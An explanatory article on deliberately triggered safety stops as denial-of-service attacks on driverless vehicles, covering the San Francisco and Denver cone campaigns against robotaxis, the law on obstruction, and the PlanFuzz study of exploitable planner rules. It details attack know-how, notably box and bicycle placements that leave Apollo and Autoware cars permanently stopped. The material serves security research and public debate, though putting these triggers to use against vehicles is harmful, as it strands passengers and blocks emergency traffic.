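# Deliberately Triggered Fallbacks as a Denial-of-Service Attack on Autonomous Systems

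## What a forced fallback is and why it denies service

A forced fallback is an attack that takes a driverless vehicle or a robot out of service by triggering its own safety behaviour. Suppose someone puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of an empty robotaxi (a self-driving taxi), or on the road just ahead of it. The car stops and cannot move the cone, so it can carry no passengers until a person comes to release it. The attacker has not broken into the software, and the car may be undamaged.

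A human driver would get out and move the cone, so the weakness matters more as more vehicles travel without a driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles and adds about four million a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. In Denver, where Waymo opened in September 2026, one man has repeatedly surrounded its cars with cones and thrown eggs at them. He used the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", according to a police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026).

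### Fallback, safe state and availability

Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, the engineering society whose document J3016 defines the levels of driving automation. Robotaxis belong to Level 4. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), summarizes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". These conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the roads, weather and hours for which the makers designed the system.

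If no human has to step in when something goes wrong, the vehicle needs a state it can fall back to. The previous edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls this the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. In the 2021 text, "fallback" is the response that leads to this state, and it is required when a failure keeps the system from driving reliably or when the system exits its operational design domain. At Level 4, the automated system must be able to perform the fallback without help.

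Read strictly, that definition excludes many stops that an outsider can cause. A car that halts for a cone may not have performed a fallback, because SAE International counts responses to objects on the road as normal operation. A wider definition is more useful for studying attacks. It defines a fallback as any reduced behaviour, such as slowing, pulling over or stopping, that a system switches to when it cannot continue normally. This also covers robots that don't operate on or near roads. A forced fallback is one that an adversary causes on purpose.

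In engineering, a "safe state" is a condition in which a machine poses no unacceptable danger. A warehouse robot can usually reach one by standing still, but a drone in flight has to land first. For a road vehicle, the safe state is called the minimal risk condition, and its form depends on the setting. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road, which might steer to the hard shoulder, and a slow urban shuttle, which might halt at once if its forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) is damaged. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, neither of which takes the vehicle to the shoulder. Stopped conditions also vary, and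 an industry group, AVSC (2025), has published a separate taxonomy of them for driverless vehicles.

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, rather than stealing from it or taking control of it. Availability is the share of time a system can do its job. In the simplest model it equals U / (U + R), where U is the average working time between stops and R is the average time from a stop until the vehicle works again. An adversary can lower availability by triggering stops often, which shrinks U, or by causing stops that take long to clear, which raises R.

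For most computer systems, secrecy and correctness of data matter at least as much as availability. For driverless fleets, Shah and Nagaraja (2019), in *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles*, rank availability above authentic control, integrity and confidentiality because they consider it the easiest for an attacker to influence.

### From trigger to recovery

A forced fallback passes through six steps, and an outsider has some influence on nearly all of them.

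1. Sensing. Cameras, radar, lidar and satellite positioning supply measurements. An outsider can change the scene itself by putting something in it, or can interfere with the measurement. Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Jamming drowns or blinds a sensor or a radio link so that it returns nothing useful.
2. Interpretation and checking. Perception software turns the measurements into objects, follows them from moment to moment and predicts where they will go. An anomaly detector may run beside it and raise an alarm when inputs or behaviour differ from what the system expects. An outsider can supply input that sets off the alarm.
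3. Planning. The planner is the software that selects whether to drive on, stop, turn or change lane. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, describe the usual design as three layers: one picks the route, a behavioural layer makes choices such as stopping or cruising, and a local layer computes the exact path. An outsider cannot reach the behavioural layer directly, but can arrange the surroundings so that its rules lead to a stop.
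4. Fallback. The vehicle slows, pulls over or stops. The adversary has nothing left to do, though the timing of the trigger has already fixed roughly where this happens.
5. Waiting. The vehicle contacts a remote assistant. In the terms of SAE International, this person gives information or advice and does not drive. One of the society's own examples is a car that stops for an object apparently too large to drive over; the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. An outsider can lengthen the wait by leaving a real obstacle in place or by disturbing the radio link.
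6. Recovery. If advice does not suffice, someone travels to the vehicle. After a jamming attack, Shah and Nagaraja assume that it stays disabled until a crew tows it out of the attacker's range and perhaps reboots it. An adversary who is still nearby can then start again.

Some triggers fail in the early steps. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), who analyzed 121 papers on sensor attacks in detail for their survey *SoK*, stress that fooling one component does not guarantee any effect on the vehicle. The error has to persist through sensor fusion, in which software combines the readings of several sensors, and then through tracking, prediction and planning. A phantom object that appears in only one frame may never cause the vehicle to brake.

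After the vehicle stops, an operator may have to get it moving again. Wan and colleagues describe a trip on which a Waymo car got stuck at traffic cones that were not blocking its road. The car called for remote help twice, but the help made the problem worse, and a roadside team had to drive out. The trip was delayed by more than ten minutes in total. No adversary was involved. Waymo did not publish a cause, but Wan and colleagues suspect the planner because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly. The episode suggests that remote operators cannot always undo a mistaken stop in seconds.

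### Real obstructions, false evidence and abnormal input

Triggers differ in what is actually true on the road, and the possible remedies differ with them.

The obstruction may be real, such as a cone, a parked car or a person in the lane. The sensors report it correctly, so better perception will not help. Wan and colleagues exclude obstacles directly ahead from their search for planner flaws because a car should stop for them. Possible remedies are a way around the object, a faster release from the stop, or a deterrent for the person who put it there.

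The evidence of a hazard may instead be false. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a spoofed lidar signal that makes the planner brake for a vehicle that doesn't exist. A camera that shows an empty road can in principle expose this false alarm. Some cases fall between a real obstruction and a false signal. For example, the sensors may accurately locate cardboard boxes beside the lane, yet a planner with overcautious rules can still treat the lane as blocked. The error is in the planner's conclusion, so a second sensor would only confirm that the boxes are there.

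Abnormal input can trigger a fallback without any hazard, real or fake. If the input differs enough from what the system expects, a detector rejects it and the vehicle stops as a precaution. Jamming can work this way. A dazzled camera shows neither an obstacle nor a clear road. The vehicle's software may be unable to distinguish a sensor that someone has blinded from one that has broken, and the shuttle in the BSI example halts for a broken one. It is debatable whether such a stop is a false alarm, since the road holds no hazard but a vehicle that drove on blind would create one. This kind of trigger is hard to design against because ignoring the alarm would be dangerous when the fault is genuine.

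### How it differs from a network flood and from a crash attack

The familiar denial-of-service attack floods a server with more traffic than its processors or connection can handle. The attacker has to keep sending traffic, and service usually returns when it stops. A forced fallback can deny service without overloading anything. The computers run normally, the network may be idle, and service is lost because of a driving decision. One input can be enough, and the vehicle may stay stopped after that input is gone. Wan and colleagues coined the term "semantic denial of service" for attacks of this kind on the planner, which work through the meaning of what the system perceives. Extra bandwidth and traffic filters, the standard defences against a flood, don't prevent an attack that uses a traffic cone.

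An attacker who wants a crash has to defeat the vehicle's safety mechanisms, for instance by hiding an obstacle from its sensors, while an attacker who wants a stop needs those mechanisms to work. A measure against collisions can therefore make forced stops easier. If a designer adds a sensor and lets any single sensor order a stop, the vehicle is less likely to miss a pedestrian, but an attacker has one more way to trigger a stop. Requiring several sensors to agree makes forced stops harder but missed pedestrians more likely.

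One attack can also combine the two aims. Shah and Nagaraja point out that an attacker might feed a car misleading information just before jamming it, so that the car bases its emergency stop on bad data and the stop becomes unsafe.

### Why the attack is cheap

The adversary needs no access to the software. In the threat model of Wan and colleagues, the adversary uses only common things such as dumped boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car. These can seem innocent as long as they follow ordinary traffic rules, which also makes it hard to prove that anyone intended an attack. Even when the intent is clear, the penalty may be small. Denver's prosecutors have so far declined to bring charges over the cones and eggs.

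Makers also have reason to design cautious vehicles, because a single fatal crash can get a company sued, suspended or shut down, whoever was at fault, while one needless stop does it little harm. Wan and colleagues hypothesise that commercial planners will therefore lean towards stopping, which would make this kind of weakness widespread. Their evidence from commercial vehicles is anecdotal. It consists of videos of stranded Waymo cars and reports from Waymo, Volvo and Uber that human drivers "bullied" their vehicles, for example by taking advantage of a cautious car that was trying to pull away from a stop sign. Still, the incentive is clear, and the same software change can lower a maker's crash risk while raising its exposure to forced stops.

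A designer may accept that an overly cautious system will sometimes stop by mistake, provided these accidental stops are rare and scattered. An adversary can trigger the same stops repeatedly and choose when and where they happen, so the designer can no longer rely on them being rare or scattered.

Some fallbacks are much easier to trigger than others. Anyone can move a traffic cone, but spoofing a lidar takes special equipment and skill. Zhang and colleagues note that newer sensors and more robust detection software make spoofing even harder.

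### Who might do it, and why

Protest is the most visible motive. People who object to driverless cars on their streets, or to the loss of driving jobs, can stop a car in public with almost no effort or expense.

Rivalry can be commercial or personal. Wan and colleagues imagine a company stranding a competitor's cars to damage its reputation. In the Denver case, the man's car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor. Tangermann (2026) therefore suggests in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that he may resent driverless cabs, but nobody has identified him, so this remains a guess.

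A delivery vehicle that halts on demand is easier to loot than one that drives off, and Shah and Nagaraja include theft of goods among the risks for their driverless couriers. A robotaxi that waits for a person in front of it to move also keeps its passenger within reach of anyone who wants to rob or harass them, whereas a human driver who feels threatened may reverse or edge past.

Some people will force a fallback just for amusement. Wan and colleagues compare the more serious incentives, which can be political or financial, to those behind attacks on internet services. They mention causing traffic jams and damaging a city's functions, goals for which the individual car hardly matters.

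### When the stopped vehicle is the hazard

A minimal risk condition reduces the risk of a crash but does not remove it, and stopping can be riskier than driving on when an outsider has chosen the place. Wan and colleagues give the example of emergency braking on a motorway exit ramp, where drivers behind do not expect a stationary car. The Waymo car at the cones stopped in the middle of the road, and other drivers had to use the oncoming lane to get past.

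A stop can also endanger people far from the car. The same paper raises the possibility of a car blocking the road in front of a police or fire station. This could delay help for people elsewhere in the city, even if the car's own occupants are safe.

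## Blocking robotaxis with traffic cones, from San Francisco to Denver

In July 2023 activists from Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars and for cycling, walking and public transport, used forced fallbacks as a form of protest in San Francisco. They rode out at night, put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis and left the cars standing in the street. Two companies, Waymo and Cruise, ran driverless taxis in the city at the time. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, has since closed its robotaxi business.

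### The Week of Cone

The group found the method by accident. *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an account in which a few members, out walking one night, noticed a disabled robotaxi with a cone on its bonnet. They could not tell whether the cone had stopped the car or someone had put it there to mark a breakdown. They tried a cone on another car, and it worked.

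On 5 July the group posted a video announcing a "Week of Cone". It chose the date because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that licenses taxi-like services, planned to vote on 13 July on whether both companies could operate in San Francisco around the clock. State restrictions then limited when and where they could operate. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the video, in which the group accused the cars of blocking buses and emergency vehicles, adding to traffic and being "a surveillance nightmare".

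The complaint about emergency vehicles had support from the city. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis since May 2022. Cars had run over fire hoses, blocked engines and driven into active fire scenes. Members also objected to who was deciding on the expansion, since San Francisco's elected supervisors had no vote. Manissa Maharawal, an academic who studies protests against the technology industry, told KQED that companies test products in the city with very little input from residents (*SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, 2023).

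Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, sent a reporter out with four members on the night of 8 July. Their rules were to stop only empty cars, keep away from bus stops, leave alone any car in the middle of an intersection, and take no cone that was marking a real hazard. The rules were meant to keep the protest "provocative" rather than disruptive, but the members couldn't always follow them. They tried to cone one Waymo with a woman inside because its windows were so dark, and she swore at them. After that they agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure a car was empty. A reader of the article also doubted the rule about cones, since workers often put cones out because a hazard is hard to see.

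SFist's *Pranksters Claim They Can Stop Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones* (2023) pointed out that the group was making robotaxis stop and block traffic, which was the very thing it was angry about. SFist still thought the weakness deserved public discussion, because a wider rollout would attract people with worse intentions than "late-night pranksters". San Francisco's transport agency said it did not endorse any action that might leave more disabled cars on the streets.

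Waymo called the coning vandalism, said that it encouraged unsafe behaviour on the roads, and promised to notify the police of unwanted interference with its cars. Cruise's spokesperson cited the company's free rides for late-night workers and more than two million meals delivered to people short of food, and said that obstructing the cars interfered with these services and risked congestion for residents. Cruise also told Taylor that the protest had little impact on its fleet.

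On 12 July, Curry (2023) reported in *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco* that the commission had postponed its 13 July vote to 10 August. It had first meant to decide by the end of June, according to the South China Morning Post's *San Francisco's race for robotaxis cleaves sharp divide over safety*. A commissioner had asked for the latest delay, and the commission did not explain why, so nothing links it to the cones. The commissioners approved the expansion on 10 August by three votes to one. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) let Waymo carry passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours with no safety driver, and Cruise received additional authority the same day. Protesters continued coning cars after the vote.

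### How long the cars stood still

The reporters who watched agree that when someone sets a cone on the bonnet, the car's hazard lights start to flash and the car stays where it is. They differ on how the stop ends. In KQED's account, the car stays frozen until somebody removes the cone. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), it is stuck until a technician arrives to reset it. Any passer-by can put the car back into service within seconds if removing the cone is enough, but if the car needs a reset, recovery takes at least as long as the technician's journey.

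The activists told Mission Local that company staff could arrive within ten minutes. In ABC7 News' *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco*, Waymo said it took an average of ten minutes to respond to an unresponsive vehicle. That average covers vehicles that stopped for any reason, and neither company published separate times for coned cars. Though quick for a breakdown, ten minutes is a long delay for a fire engine stuck behind the car. Nicholson noted that a fire can double in size in a minute.

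On the night that Mission Local watched, the group stopped three cars in about an hour and a half. Two of them, a Waymo and a Cruise, stood together in the middle of Steiner Street. On its most successful night that week, the group stopped about ten cars. The stops did not form one big jam, and some cars were stopped more than once. After recovery, a car returned to the same streets, where the same people could stop it again. Each Cruise vehicle had its own name, and members sometimes recognised one they had already stopped. By 25 July, KSL TV reported that dozens of cars had been stopped in two weeks.

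A rough calculation supports Cruise's claim that the campaign hardly affected its fleet. KQED reported that Waymo had about 100 cars out at any time and that Cruise ran 300 at night, until the state made Cruise halve its fleet in August after a collision with a fire engine. Before that cut, the two fleets' 400 cars provided 24,000 vehicle-minutes of service an hour. On the campaign's best night, ten stops of ten minutes each removed 100 vehicle-minutes, less than half a percent of one hour's service. Even if every recovery had taken a full hour, the loss would have been 2.5 percent of that hour's service.

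Availability looks worse for a single car. If someone repeatedly stops a car with a cone after 50 minutes of driving, and it waits ten minutes for help each time, its availability is 50 / (50 + 10), or about 83 percent. A handful of cyclists can do this to a few cars on one route, but doing it to a fleet would take far more people or a trigger that works on many cars at once.

An organiser told KQED that the group wanted a funny image of a car with billions of dollars of investment behind it, disabled by a common traffic cone. Disrupting service was not really the aim, so stopping three cars with a photographer present was enough. One of the group's posts drew about 4.6 million views, and some 35 media outlets asked for interviews.

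### Why a cone on the bonnet works

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why the cars stopped. Journalists and activists have offered several explanations, which would call for different repairs.

In the account that Schneier quotes, the group guessed that the cone partly blocks the lidar on the roof. A car that has lost part of its view has good reason to stop, and a human driver could not drive safely with a cone in the way either. If the guess is right, the cone is a crude form of jamming, and a manufacturer could respond by placing sensors so that no single object hides much of the road.

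The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* gives a different account, attributed to the group's videos, in which any fairly large object on the bonnet will stop the car and a cone is just the handiest. On this view, the cone's shape and colour are irrelevant. The car stops because it has detected something resting on it, and driving off might throw the object into the road or drag it along.

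Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as sure signs of an emergency. If so, the cone stops the car because of what it means, and the protest is a semantic denial of service. Cones mark a piece of road as closed, and a cone on the bonnet stays directly ahead however far the car moves.

Placing other objects on the bonnet could help distinguish these explanations. A cardboard box the size of a cone should stop the car if the problem is a covered sensor or a foreign object, but not if the car is responding to the cone as a traffic sign. A low, flat object that blocks no sensor should stop the car if the problem is a foreign object, but not if it is a covered sensor. The 2023 coverage reports no such test, and no company has confirmed any of the explanations. Neither company answered KQED's question about why cones disable the cars. Waymo told Mission Local that "this understanding of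 how AVs operate" was incorrect, but did not offer a correct one.

Ziwen Wan, the lead author of *Too Afraid to Drive*, repeated to KQED that makers favour caution, though his own findings came from open-source data and not from Cruise or Waymo. That caution explains why a doubtful situation ends in a stop, but not what the car found doubtful about a cone. (Exploitable planning rules are the subject of the next section.)

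Readers who commented under Schneier's post disagreed about whether this counts as a security flaw. One thought the car was right to stop when an unknown object landed on its bonnet, because stopping is better than continuing without more information. Another agreed that the car must not drive off, because the cone would be an insecure load that could fall and hurt someone, but he argued that the system is flawed because nobody aboard has both the authority and the physical ability to remove the cone. The second reader's argument is stronger. A correct decision to stop can still create a weakness if anyone can cause the stop and only a few people can end it. His argument also suggests that the remedy is a quicker way to clear the car, since a car that ignored objects on its bonnet would be more dangerous.

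### Denver in the autumn of 2026

Three years later, cones were again holding Waymo cars in place, this time in Denver. The man mentioned in the previous section routinely pulls his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, making it stop. He takes orange cones from his boot and sets them around the Waymo. Then he throws eggs at it, sometimes from his seat, and drives away.

Waymo counts at least 30 episodes since it began service in Denver in September, or around three a week. According to Slashdot, a Waymo investigator reported seven episodes to the Denver police, and only those seven are believed to be the work of the same man. Tangermann dates all seven to October. Stumpf attributes all 30 to him, which may be true but goes further than the police file as Slashdot describes it.

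The financial damage was small. Waymo puts it at about $2,000 for cleaning, which is roughly $67 per episode if it covers all 30, or a little under $290 if it covers only the seven in the police file. Neither figure includes lost fares. Waymo also had to take the cars out of service to clean them. The eggs probably did more harm in this respect than the cones, because a car with egg on its cameras and windows has to go back to a depot, while a clean car can pick up its next passenger once someone removes the cones. Waymo has not said how long the cars were out of service.

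The Denver man also used traffic cones but had little else in common with the San Francisco group, Safe Street Rebel. The group wanted publicity, gave many interviews and tied its campaign to a public vote. The Denver man has issued no statement, and the only hint of a motive is his car's link to Lyft drivers. The San Francisco group avoided harming the cars, while those in Denver came back dirty. In San Francisco the companies mostly lost staff time, and neither published a figure for it.

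The methods also differ. In San Francisco people put the cone on the car, while in Denver a parked car blocks the Waymo and cones on the road stop it from driving around. Tangermann writes that Waymo's cars treat cones as marking no-go zones. That explains the Denver method better than a covered sensor would, since a cone standing on the road doesn't touch the car or hide much from a lidar on its roof. Tangermann's article also says the method obstructs the cars' cameras, but that seems to be carried over from the 2023 story.

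The Denver episodes show that one person with a car and a few cones can still immobilise a Waymo on a city street, after three years of development and at least 30 chances for the company to respond in the same city. They don't settle whether a cone on the bonnet still disables its cars, because the man does not appear to have tried it. The Denver result is less damning than it sounds, because the Corolla is a real obstruction that would briefly hold up a human driver too. Waymo could train its cars to push past cones, but cones protect road workers and mark open trenches, and a car trained this way would eventually push past one that marked a real hazard.

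### When someone is inside

With its rule about empty cars, Safe Street Rebel recognised that forcing a car to stop is a different act when it has a passenger. The most serious case on record happened in San Francisco's Marina district late one night in May 2026, when two people attacked a stationary Waymo with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) summarises Watson's account, which became public in July. The attackers battered the car for about ten minutes and shattered the windscreen in front of him. He couldn't sound the horn or get Waymo's customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger.

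Ten minutes is also the average response time that Waymo quoted in 2023. That is reasonable for an empty car at the side of a street, but far too long for a passenger while attackers are breaking the windows, and a technician would be the wrong person to send. Barmann does not say what had immobilised the car, so the attack may not have begun as a forced fallback, but once the car had stopped, its cautious behaviour helped the attackers.

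Commenters on Schneier's post had argued about such ambushes in 2023. One replied to a warning about them that a robotaxi is a bad place to commit a crime, because it can call the police and send them pictures of the culprits. Another objected that the police may take many minutes to come and that the pictures will show masks and black hoodies.

The 2026 cases support the sceptic. Cameras may deter some people, but they did not shorten Watson's ten-minute incident. Watson asked Waymo for the video its car would have recorded, but the company refused, saying he had no proper legal basis for the request. The police classified the attack as "malicious mischief" and, by Barmann's account, could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges. In Denver, the police have photographs and video of the man and his car but still have not identified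 him.

A crowd can cause the same standstill without planning to. Wang's *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco* describes another incident in the Marina, in which people surrounded a Waymo shortly before 2 a.m. and several men climbed onto it while others cheered. At one point three Waymos were stalled. The surrounded car was empty and had no visible damage. When police officers arrived and moved the crowd aside, it drove off by itself, a little hesitantly. No technician had to come, because the obstruction was gone and the car needed no reset. Recovery time from this kind of obstruction depends on how quickly someone with authority can clear the street.

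Passengers would be safer if the car could do more than wait. A remote assistant might immediately open a voice line, sound the horn or call the police, all without moving the car. Letting the car creep forward through a group of people would be riskier. It could free a frightened passenger, but it could also injure a pedestrian who had merely stepped in front of the car, and the software would have to tell the two situations apart, even in the dark.

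### The law on getting in the way

A spokesman for Denver's district attorney explained the decision to the *Denver Post*: "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Prosecutors regard the matter as civil for now, but they are collecting evidence of possible damage and working with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to make the man stop. On 3 December, Stumpf reported that officials were still examining whether his actions amount to a crime. Waymo disputes that there was no damage, since it had to withdraw the cars and pay to have them cleaned.

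The disagreement matters because a denial of service can leave the car intact, and an offence that requires damage does not cover that. Such an offence is more likely to apply to the eggs than to the cones, if it applies to either. Colorado also has offences that do not require damage. One criminal statute covers obstructing a street so that passage becomes impossible or unreasonably inconvenient, and another covers tampering with someone's property to cause inconvenience or annoyance. A court would have to decide whether placing cones around a taxi fits either description, and the prosecutors did not mention these statutes in their one-sentence explanation.

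California's position in 2023 was no clearer. The San Francisco police did not tell Mission Local whether coning was a crime, and the activists insisted on anonymity with KQED because they weren't sure either. A commenter on the Mission Local article listed three sections of the state's Vehicle Code that might apply, and each has a difficulty:

- Section 10852 forbids injuring or tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent. It is probably the closest fit, but a prosecutor would have to show that resting a cone on the bonnet is tampering.
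- Section 10853 covers people who climb into or onto a vehicle in order to commit malicious mischief, or who meddle with its controls. That could describe the men on top of the Waymo in the Marina, but not someone who places a cone and walks away.
- Section 21701 forbids interfering with a driver, or with a vehicle's mechanism, in a way that affects the driver's control. The legislature wrote it with a human driver in mind, and a robotaxi has none.

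Waymo called the protest vandalism, but California's Penal Code defines vandalism as defacing, damaging or destroying property, and a cone normally does none of these. The state's prosecutors have used the charge where the facts supported it, as in the summer of 2025, when they charged a man with felony vandalism over four incidents involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, according to Barmann. Another section of the Penal Code makes it an offence to wilfully and maliciously obstruct a person's free movement in a street. An empty robotaxi has no passenger to obstruct, so Safe Street Rebel's rule may have protected its members as well as passengers, although drivers stuck behind the car could still complain.

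California's recent rule-making has concentrated on the vehicles rather than the people who interfere with them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the new rules the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. They add oversight and enforcement for the vehicles and allow heavy driverless trucks on the roads. Selika Josiah Talbott, a former federal adviser on vehicle regulation, told Wang that police should also handle cases of people interfering with the cars "very strictly, at least in the beginning to send a message". After the Marina crowd dispersed, the police did not confirm any arrest or citation.

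An operator can also sue, as Waymo did in San Francisco in 2024 in cases involving physical damage such as slashed tyres. A suit over obstruction alone would be harder to win but possible. American courts recognise a claim called trespass to chattels, which means interfering with another person's movable property, and an owner can recover for lost use even if the property comes back undamaged. But the loss of use must last for a substantial time, so a ten-minute stop may not qualify. Waymo would first have to identify the person responsible, but thirty stops by the same person would make a better case. A court could also order that person to keep away from the cars, which would matter more to Waymo than $2,000.

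In England and Wales, the Highways Act 1980 makes it an offence to wilfully obstruct free passage along a highway without lawful excuse, and prosecutors don't have to prove damage. The Road Traffic Act 1988 adds a more serious offence for anyone who intentionally puts something on a road or interferes with a vehicle when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. It also forbids tampering with the brakes or other mechanism of a vehicle on the road.

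The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reviewed whether these offences would suit driverless vehicles and published a joint report in 2022. They proposed clarifying that tampering includes tampering with a vehicle's software, and creating a more serious offence for wrongful interference that leads to death or serious injury. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed from their review, deals mainly with how vehicles are authorised and who is responsible for how they drive. The Commissions' proposals on interference concerned danger to people, so a man who fenced in an empty taxi on a quiet English street would more likely be charged with obstructing the highway, as he would for blocking a van with a driver.

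## Cautious driving rules that an outsider can exploit

The Corolla in Denver actually blocks the road. In their 2022 study of semantic denial of service, Wan and colleagues looked instead for planner rules that keep a vehicle from proceeding because of a harmless object. An outsider can use such rules to make the vehicle stop needlessly or to prevent a manoeuvre that the trip depends on, such as a lane change before a turn.

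The researchers searched the code of Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, two driving systems that anyone can download and that can run a real car on public roads. One of Apollo's rules is simple enough to work through by hand.

### A clear lane that counts as blocked

Before Apollo's planner follows a lane, it checks whether the car will fit. It starts with the two lane lines as the left and right limits of the free space. If a stationary object stands near the left line, the planner moves the left limit to the object's inner edge plus a safety margin of 0.4 m, but only if this narrows the space. It does the same on the right. If the remaining space is narrower than the car's default width of 2.11 m, the planner treats the lane as blocked.

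Now suppose there is a cardboard box just outside each lane line. Neither box is in the lane, but each margin reaches 0.4 m into it. In a lane of width w, the free space is w − 0.8 m, so the planner treats the lane as blocked whenever

w − 0.8 < 2.11, that is, whenever w < 2.91 m.

A lane 2.9 m wide fails the test by one centimetre, even though the car would fit between the boxes with almost 40 cm to spare on each side. If the road has only one lane, the car stops and stays there. Without the boxes, it would drive down the same lane normally, because the planner requires no margin from a painted line.

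Apollo's version of the flaw affects only narrow streets. A single box removes only 0.4 m of usable width, so it could block only a lane narrower than 2.51 m, which is below the 2.7 m minimum that Wan and colleagues give for an urban lane. On a typical highway lane of 3.6 m, even two boxes outside the lines leave enough room. Autoware's margin is 1.2 m, three times Apollo's, so its version affects single-lane roads up to 4.35 m wide, which includes most ordinary ones.

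### How PlanFuzz searches for needless stops

A planner contains many rules like this one, and reading them all by hand would be slow, so Wan and colleagues built PlanFuzz to find the exploitable ones. It is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs and checks for errors. An unnecessary stop is harder to recognise than the crashes most fuzzers look for, because stopping is often right.

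PlanFuzz therefore needs a definition of a needless stop. Wan and colleagues supply one with what they call planning invariants. Each invariant names a driving situation, some conditions on the surrounding objects, and the manoeuvre that the car should not give up while those conditions hold. For following a single lane, the conditions are roughly these:

- every stationary object is off the road;
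- every other vehicle is behind the car or in the opposite lane;
- every pedestrian is off the road and not heading towards the car or its lane.

Each invariant is a set of conditions under which the planner should not order a stop. If the planner orders one anyway, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. The team wrote eight invariants, for situations from lane following to parking, and based them on common driving norms such as those in a driver's handbook.

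PlanFuzz then generates objects that obey the conditions. It places them at random and corrects any that break a condition, for instance by shifting a box from the lane, where the car ought to stop for it, to the roadside. It also gives moving objects speeds and paths that respect traffic rules. The planner receives the true position and size of every object directly, without using cameras or lidar, so misperception cannot cause a needless stop. This matters because roadside clutter can mislead perception too. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) describes arrangements of everyday objects that made Apollo break 15 Chinese traffic laws. In one, a harmless layout of bins overloaded the perception software and made it misread a traffic light.

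PlanFuzz also needs to measure how close it is to finding a flaw. It uses values inside the planner's code, because the planner's output shows the car driving normally until the moment it stops. In the lane example, the free space shrinks from 2.7 m towards 2.11 m as the boxes move inwards, and the search can track that number long before the decision changes. For each comparison in the code that bears on the stop, PlanFuzz multiplies the number of steps of program logic between the comparison and the stop order by how far the comparison is from changing its result. The sum of these products, with less weight on comparisons that affect the stop only indirectly, is the distance to a flaw. PlanFuzz keeps the arrangements with the smallest distances, alters and recombines them, and tries again.

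PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. It took 4.5 times as long without the distance measure and 3.6 times as long without the correction of object positions. A general-purpose fuzzer found no flaws in repeated 24-hour runs. The comparison slightly favors PlanFuzz, because every run began from a situation in which the full tool had already succeeded.

### Nine flaws in three planners

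Wan and colleagues ran PlanFuzz on the planners of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, starting from 40 simulated drives. They found nine flaws, with at least one in each planner.

| Situation | Harmless trigger | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo, changing lane | A car following behind | Never changes lane, may never arrive |
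| Apollo, passing a blocked spot in the oncoming lane | A vehicle or object ahead of the one that blocks the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo, passing a blocked spot in the oncoming lane | A box off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo, traffic lights | A person standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo, traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
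| Apollo, stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware, following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware, following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Seven of the nine flaws can leave the car permanently stopped. The team confirmed that all the Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

They also checked every flaw by hand and found no false positives. That result depends on the invariants, which are judgements about normal driving. Most are hard to dispute, since no driver waits for a parked bicycle. The person standing near the traffic lights is a less clear case. Under Britain's Highway Code, for example, drivers turning at a junction should give way to people waiting to cross. A short wait there would be good driving, and the flaw is that Apollo's car keeps waiting for someone who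 never crosses. PlanFuzz can also miss flaws, so a planner that passes its tests may still have some.

To see whether the flaws matter outside the planner, the team tested three of them more than ten times in a simulator running the complete driving software, including perception. In the Autoware test, the car began braking as soon as it detected two boxes beside the road and stopped about 10 m short of them. It was still there half an hour later, and the team confirmed from the code that it would never leave.

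The second test used a four-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier, and it counts anything within 5 m of a lane as waiting in that lane. It added bicycles parked off the road to the list and never removed them. The car waited at an empty intersection, and Apollo's timeouts for such waits did not end this one.

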